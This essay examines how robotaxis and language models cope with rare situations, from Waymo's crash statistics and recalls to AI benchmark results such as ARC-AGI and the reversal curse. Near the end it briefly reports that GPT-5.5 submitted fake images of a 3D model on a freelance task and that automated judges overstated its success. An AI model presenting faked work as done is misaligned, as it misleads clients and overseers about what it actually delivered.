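Every row has infinitely many types, yet the share of new ones still falls towards zero, so the argument from infinity is wrong as stated. In the bottom row, though, the share falls so slowly that the decline makes almost no practical difference, and to that extent the argument is right.

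Applying the estimate to a real fleet takes some judgement, for example about whether a sofa and an armchair on the road are one type or two. A log also contains only what the car or its staff noticed, and a new city or a new kind of vehicle brings types that nobody could have predicted from the old log. A new type may also be harmless, if the car handles it correctly.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, has used the idea of a heavy tail to argue against fixing surprises one at a time. Suppose two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, or about 100 in 100 million miles. Fleet A's surprises come in ten equally common types, so it has met each type about ten times, and its engineers can fix them all. Fleet B's come in 100,000 equally common types, so it has met only about 100 of them, nearly all once. Fixing all of those would remove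 only 0.1% of the danger.

Both fleets have the same crash record until the repairs begin, so crash statistics are no use for telling them apart. The Good–Turing estimate does differ, because the chance that the next surprise is of a new type is almost zero for fleet A and almost 100% for fleet B. Nobody outside the companies knows which fleet real robotaxis resemble more, and the answer depends partly on the software. Making a car stop for any solid object in its lane is a single repair that covers thousands of fleet B's types, and many of those types would not be surprises for a network that recombines familiar parts correctly.

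A large fleet also meets many situations that are rare for any one driver. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so something that happens to a person once in a lifetime has happened to Waymo's cars more than 250 times. Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled such situations badly. This argument is convincing for events like a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but not for events that happen once in 1,000 lifetimes.

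### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. All three figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

To build the benchmark, Waymo counts the vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates and divides the total by the miles people drive there. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because each police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

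Police records also miss many crashes involving human drivers. Waymo corrects the injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate human crash rates slightly.

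The type of crash matters as much as the total.

| Injury crashes over the same distance | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With no other road user | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's cars have nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections. Almost half of the injury crashes they still have are rear-end collisions, the type of crash where they differ least from human drivers. In many of these, the Waymo is probably the car in front, which can do little to prevent the collision.

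The 95% figure rests on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo judges injury severity from police reports and leaves a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. But the estimate has hardly changed as the miles have accumulated. It was 92% at about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million.

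Waymo includes deaths in this category but does not compare them separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result, so the figures do not show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Passing 275 million miles will not settle the question by itself, because that threshold applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. As indirect evidence, Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful for common kinds of fatal crash, but a simulation tests only the dangers that people have included in it.

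### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo compares its cars with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site that covers street safety, considers this standard far too low. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. It can address the objection that its cars are simply newer than most. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than all drivers, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

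Some of Waymo's cars drive without a passenger, so there are fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The cities where Waymo operates also get almost no snow, and its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Although the figures are good evidence about the streets where Waymo drives, they are weak evidence about anywhere else.

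The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' crash reports one by one and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records. For example, they excluded scraped undercarriages and kept any crash that set off an airbag.

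IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate, which must therefore have been about 4 per million miles. The study also confirms the pattern in rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

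The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure probably reflects a small sample, since Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. Waymo's own data now cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

The IIHS result for San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA suggests that it may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If drivers in San Francisco seldom report minor crashes, police records will make them look safer than they are. The two figures also measure different outcomes, and Waymo may be better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor damage.

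Teoh and colleagues had to make many judgements by hand, and another team might have decided differently. Their standard may well put Waymo at a disadvantage, since people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would. IIHS concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". It also warns that the method will not scale as the fleet grows, and that the other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

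### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the children have crossed. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating a Waymo that had stopped for a bus in Atlanta and then driven around it. The car passed close to children getting off, and went by the extended stop arm on the other side (NHTSA, 2025).

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers its recall of 3,067 vehicles that December. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Cars with this release sometimes stopped for a school bus, then moved on to clear the road because the software determined that they were blocking the bus.

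By Waymo's account, the software had two sensible rules, to wait for a stopped school bus and to avoid blocking a bus, and it applied the wrong one when both seemed relevant. Waymo did not attribute the error to a failure to recognise the bus. The error resembles a failure of systematic generalisation, but it is unclear from the recall report whether the choice came from a trained network or a hand-written rule.

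Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before it released the faulty software, so those miles could not show how the new version would handle school buses. Police issued 12 citations for school-bus violations between 25 September and 14 November. That is roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported at the time, and is about the same as the rate of Waymo's injury crashes. None of the violations led to a collision, so crash rates do not include them.

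Waymo had updated every car by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. However, Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made changes. The district also asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

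On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a repair worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update. Some may have happened because the update missed versions of the original fault, and others because the cars had different problems with school buses that the update was never meant to fix.

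An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows that a failure can also come from a remote assistant's mistake. A Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out, the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

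Eleven days later, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened a separate investigation. The collision alone does not show that the software was at fault, because any driver might have hit the child. It is fair to ask, though, whether the software should have been driving more slowly near children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars.

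### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Perception had worked well enough, but the car made the wrong decision. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. As an immediate measure, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. The final repair was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

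Roadworks on freeways caused more persistent trouble. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at detecting closures. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have recognised it but prioritised avoiding other hazards.

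On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of roadworks, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury.

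The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing cars that had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Three cars had just driven into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to pass a "traffic break", in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind it. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

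Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. By the end of November Waymo had no final repair for this problem and was relying on keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and Waymo already had a software fix for it.

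| Date of recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still loading or unloading | Software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes without stopping | Weather restrictions and maps, with a final repair to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones on freeways | Software, planning around known closures, and more remote help |
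| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final repair to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software |

Mack Hogan, a motoring journalist, was also confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, he argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules, and that the social part is hardest for robotaxis. A traffic break is a good example because the lanes, the police car and its flashing lights are all familiar, and a driver who has never seen them used this way can work out what they mean together.

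The return of the roadworks problem also fits Koopman's argument, but the evidence is inconclusive because a count of failures does not show how many closures the cars handled correctly. If Waymo drove many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring, the June update could have lowered the failure rate without eliminating the failures.

### How both records can be true

Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and much worse in particular situations, because rare situations add very little to an average. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 contains an unusual scene, and that a Waymo is 100 times as likely as a person to have an injury crash there. A person has 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the Waymo's rate there would be 377. Its overall rate would rise only from 0.670 to about 0.674, and Waymo would still report an 82% reduction.

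Most human crashes also have little to do with unusual scenes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. A computer doesn't get drunk, distracted or tired, so it can avoid a large share of crashes without interpreting strange situations any better than people do. Waymo's low crash rate shows that its cars handle the common dangers of city driving very well, but it is much weaker evidence that they generalise systematically.

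The two records also cover different roads and different events. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened, because it has driven too few miles on them. A car that drives past a school bus or through a line of cones affects a crash rate only if it hits something. Waymo notes in the school-bus recall that its collision avoidance kept working while the cars broke the rule, which is probably one reason nobody was hurt. But a construction crew relies on drivers to stay out of a closed lane, and the longer such incursions continue, the more likely it is that someone will be hurt.

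The averages are even less reassuring because the cars share software. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and five had done so on one day in April. The formula behind the 3/n rule would treat the May incidents as seven independent events, although they are closer to one error repeated across seven cars. A long record of scattered crashes is little help in estimating how many cars would fail together if an earthquake or a city-wide power cut put the whole fleet in the same unfamiliar situation.

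According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), regulators who allow imperfect cars on the road could help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a backlash after a bad crash could stop the industry. California barred Waymo only from the freeways, where the failures had recurred, and left its cars on the city streets where their record is strong.

### A fleet is more than a neural network

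Waymo's record cannot settle the argument about deep learning, though both sides sometimes use it that way, because its cars combine trained networks with detailed maps, laser and radar sensors, and remote staff who answer questions. Waymo says remote assistance provides context in "challenging or uncommon situations", the situations that critics of deep learning have in mind. It also says this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

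Waymo therefore deserves credit for a safe system, but the crash figures do not show how much of that safety comes from the networks. A mile can pass without a crash because a laser sensor found an object that the camera network missed, or because a remote assistant identified a scene that the software could not. Likewise, a failure does not necessarily mean that the networks misread the scene. A person gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, and on the flooded road the car detected the water but made a bad decision about it.

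Waymo's remedies are mixed in the same way. It responded to the flood with weather restrictions and new map data, and to the roadworks partly with advance information about closures and more help from remote staff. These measures may prevent further incidents without making any network better at interpreting a flood or a row of cones. If the incidents stop, that will be good evidence that Waymo has controlled the danger, but not that its networks have learned to generalise.

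Researchers would need more than a crash count to test the networks themselves. They would need records of what the networks detected and predicted in each unusual scene, and of which other part of the system, if any, corrected their mistakes. They would also need to know how often the cars requested help and what the cars would have done without a response.

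## Where do language models fail on rare inputs?

Researchers can test a language model more directly than they can test a robotaxi, by changing a few words of a prompt and comparing the answers. Between 2023 and 2025, they found many tasks that models could do in a common form but not in a rare one. Some of these weaknesses follow from how the models are trained. But by late 2026, the best models could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only repeat familiar patterns.

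### Why common text is easier

A language model spends most of its training predicting each word of a text from the words before it, which is called autoregression. For a text of T words, the loss is

−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows in the training data.

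McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out which mistakes training on next-word prediction should cause and then looked for them. Their best-known test uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of two turns "dog" into "fqi", and a shift of 13 turns it into "qbt". Internet users have long used the shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide jokes and puzzle answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded rot-13 much more accurately than shifts that seldom appear online, whereas a system that had learned the general rule would decode them all equally well.

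The hidden message matters too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely piece of English, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Bayes' rule shows why:

p(answer | cipher) ∝ p(cipher | answer) × p(answer)

Suppose the correct decoding of a message is "the water was very colt", but the model carries out the shift imperfectly, so the evidence from the letters favours "colt" over "cold" by only 10 to 1. If "cold" is 1,000 times as likely as "colt" after "the water was very", the model will favour "cold" by 100 to 1 and get the message wrong. A model that decoded the letters exactly would rule out "cold", however common the word is. The preference for common text therefore does most harm when the result of the procedure is uncertain, and it is usually most uncertain for procedures that were rare in the model's training data.

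McCoy and colleagues also point out that it is remarkable for a system trained to predict words to decode a cipher at all. In 2024 they repeated the tests on o1, an early reasoning model, which was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. o1 did much better than GPT-4 but was still less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence.

### Facts learned in one direction

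*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. For example, a model that learns that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" may be unable to say who directed the film, though a person could. The researchers had GPT-4 invent this director and film, along with other names and descriptions, and paired them at random so that no model could have met the facts before. They then trained GPT-3 on several wordings of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order.

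The model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions when the description had come before the name in training, and for none when the name had come first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) adds that in the second case the correct name was no more probable than a random one. It also found that models could often pick the right answer from a list if the name had come first in training. The models had therefore learned some of the information but could not retrieve it by starting from the description.

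The same asymmetry appears with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the training data may contain more text about the celebrities, but it is consistent with the experiment.

The loss function largely explains the result. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the film's title more probable after the director's name. It doesn't train the network to produce the name after the title, so the network can reach a very low loss without learning that direction. Well-known facts appear online in both orders, which hides the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that not every fact can appear in both orders, even with the whole internet as training data, because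 of Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and a great many are very rare.

Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. The example then becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions with the same amount of computation. They also beat standard models on ordinary tests when both had the same amount of data. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared two existing models on a reversed test. GLM, which learns partly by filling gaps using the words on both sides, scored about 80%, while Llama, which only predicts forwards, scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a different objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

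As with the steering angles, a better objective corrects a fault that more data would only hide. The reversal curse is also weaker evidence about reasoning than its name suggests. Berglund and colleagues found that a model easily reverses a fact given in the prompt, so the weakness is in recalling facts learned in training. A model that can look facts up will often avoid the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) revisits the curse with models trained in both directions.

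### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar details

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that GPT-4 did well and changed one assumption in each. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 27 + 35 = 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less accurately in base 9. The other tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and programming in a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero.

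The researchers asked control questions to check that the model had recognised each change. It usually answered them correctly, which suggests that it could recognise the new rule but not apply it reliably. As with the ciphers, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in rarely used bases. GPT-4 still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, so it had learned something more general than a list of sums. People would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, although a careful person with a pencil would eventually get the right answer.

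In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which may have been in their training data. The difference was tiny for the strongest models, so memorisation can't explain much of their scores.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 points in weaker models and by 17.5 points in o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of that day's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so "use every number" is a shortcut like "grass means cow". Part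 of the drop may come from reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant, since a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis don't count.

Models from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how current ones would do on these tests. The best models in 2026 can play a game with unknown rules, so they should have little trouble with base 9. They may still pay misplaced attention to wording, because that problem has less to do with ability, and even GPT-5 was sensitive to harmless rewording.

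### A dog with five legs

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show the same preference for the usual answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of 91 well-known animals, each with one extra leg, and asked models to count the legs. The set included 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, each at three image sizes, for a total of 273 pictures.

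Five leading models from early 2025 were right about 2% of the time when counting the legs of animals shown with an extra leg. They usually answered "four" for a five-legged dog. They gave correct answers for ordinary animals, so counting was not the difficulty. They made the same kind of mistake when a fourth stripe was added to a three-stripe logo, and with altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17%. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture raised the average by about two percentage points.

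Bayes' rule applies here as it does to the cipher. Almost every dog in the training data has four legs, so a model needs very clear visual evidence before "five" becomes the more probable answer, and a slightly blurred fifth leg is not enough. Favouring "four" is sensible on ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a shadow, a tail or another dog, but it leads to the wrong answer when the dog really does have five legs.

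A five-legged dog is a new combination of familiar parts, so this was a failure of systematic generalisation in the strict sense. It is also a harder test than the photographs of new combinations that CLIP handled well, because choosing the right caption seldom requires counting parts. A vision system in a car faces a similar risk if it reports how a scene usually looks instead of what is there. The driving models that drew roads outside the cameras' view, in places their training data had covered, may have been doing this.

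Researchers were still diagnosing the bias in May 2026 (*CounterCount*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas where the company's newest models have improved. However, models could score better on visual tasks on average and still have the bias, because ordinary tests include very few pictures that contradict common knowledge.

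### Long puzzles

Reasoning models were supposed to solve unfamiliar problems by working through them step by step. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave them four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for 3 discs and 1,023 for 10.

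Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero beyond a size that depended on the model. Near this point, the models began to write less reasoning, although the problems were harder and the output limit allowed more. Including the correct procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had a basic limit on how far their reasoning could scale.

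The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes much of the collapse to the test. One puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs, but the test counted every answer to those versions as a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, models often stopped partway through a long list of moves and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When asked for a program to print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one.

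Longer answers also lower scores for a reason unrelated to understanding: they contain more chances for error. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 8 discs in 77% of attempts, 10 discs in 36%, and 12 discs in under 2%. In that case, the apparent collapse comes from a small, constant error rate applied over more moves.

The reply acknowledges that most models failed well before they ran out of space, so its explanation for those failures is that the models stopped early, not that they hit a hard limit. Length also doesn't explain why, in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write about 100 correct moves of the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four moves of a river crossing that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a standard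 exercise for programmers. If they are right, this result shows the same pattern as the rot-13 result, and is better evidence of a weakness on rare inputs than the collapse that made the paper famous.

### Tests with unfamiliar rules

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them by practising a particular skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test was still unbeaten five years after he published it. During that year's competition, the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, against a target of 85%.

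Early results on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, seemed to confirm the critics' view. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the original puzzles but 3% on the new ones, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats anything below 5% as noise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in that year's competition was 24%. But in December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A survey published a few months later, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), still put large language models below 20% and reported fundamental gaps in how they explore unfamiliar environments.

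ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests exploration directly through simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player receives a 64 by 64 grid of colours and a set of permitted actions, and must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model that solves a level by trying everything therefore scores close to zero on that level.

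At launch, the best model scored 0.51%. By July the record was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September GPT-6 scored 99.95%. The results below come from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, except o3's, which come from the ARC-AGI-2 paper.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
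|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | Not yet released |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the strongest evidence against the claim that networks trained on an objective can't handle anything new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra, a version of GPT-6, with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games.

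Astra's notes show part of how it did this. For each game, it made up a shorthand to record the objects, their positions and the rules it had inferred, and it used these notes to plan several moves ahead. When it could also run code, it built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. These are separate symbols and reusable rules of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but they appear in the model's written output, so they don't show how the network represents the game internally.

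In the middle rows of the table, however, GPT-5.6 solved over 92% of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small still had the same gap in November. Both tests use unfamiliar rules, but success on ARC-AGI-2's static grids was a poor predictor of success in ARC-AGI-3's games. This supports Chollet's warning that a high score on one task is weak evidence of general ability. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't guarantee success on later tests.

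Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and stores its notes. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. With this harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting and 17.5% at a low one. A second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, raised its best score to 99.9% and cost less to run. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the second. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

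The second harness gives the model no information about the game, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what the model can do. But a system whose score drops by 30 points when it loses part of its working memory is not robust, and a user may not know which conditions apply. The setup also matters a great deal in other results. Zeng and colleagues had earlier models write each game's rules as a program and test its predictions against what happened. By their own measurement, the models then scored about 99% on the public games, when the best official score on the hidden ones was under 8%.

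Systems from outside the largest companies now also have this kind of ability. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, all with programs that run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have rejected. The system was not trained on the test games, so it learned about them only by playing them.

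ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The games are small, they have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Driving has none of these properties, and a driver can't learn the controls by trial and error.

### One success and many

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had remained unproved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent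 checkers had accepted it.

No training example contained this proof, so a system that could only reproduce familiar text would not have helped to find it. This rules out the strongest version of the criticism, but we learn much less from it about how often Claude makes mistakes, because a proof checker can discard almost any number of them. If a system finds a valid proof once in 100 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500. By contrast, nothing discards a driving system's mistakes. If it handles an odd scene correctly 99 times in 100, it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 such scenes without a failure.

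Paid work falls in between, since a client can reject a bad result but usually wants a good one the first time. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

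Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July result, a second agent checked the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. Still, a sixteenfold increase in about a year is remarkable on work so varied, which nobody designed as a test for AI.

A client would nevertheless have rejected more than half of Fable 5.2's projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported similar results on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. These failures show that a model can contribute to a historic proof and still be unreliable at everyday work. They don't show a particular weakness on rare inputs, because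 the jobs were ordinary.

Developers also can't easily hand the checking to another model. On the freelance projects, automated judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Lean's checkers are valuable because they can't make this sort of mistake, but most work has no equivalent checker.

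### Forecasting rare failures

A developer might test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, and users might then send it billions. If the model passes every test, that puts an upper limit on its failure rate, as a crash-free record does for a fleet of cars, but a rate below that limit could still mean many failures across billions of prompts. Researchers can learn more from a language model's tests than from a car's crash record, because they can measure how close the model came to failing.

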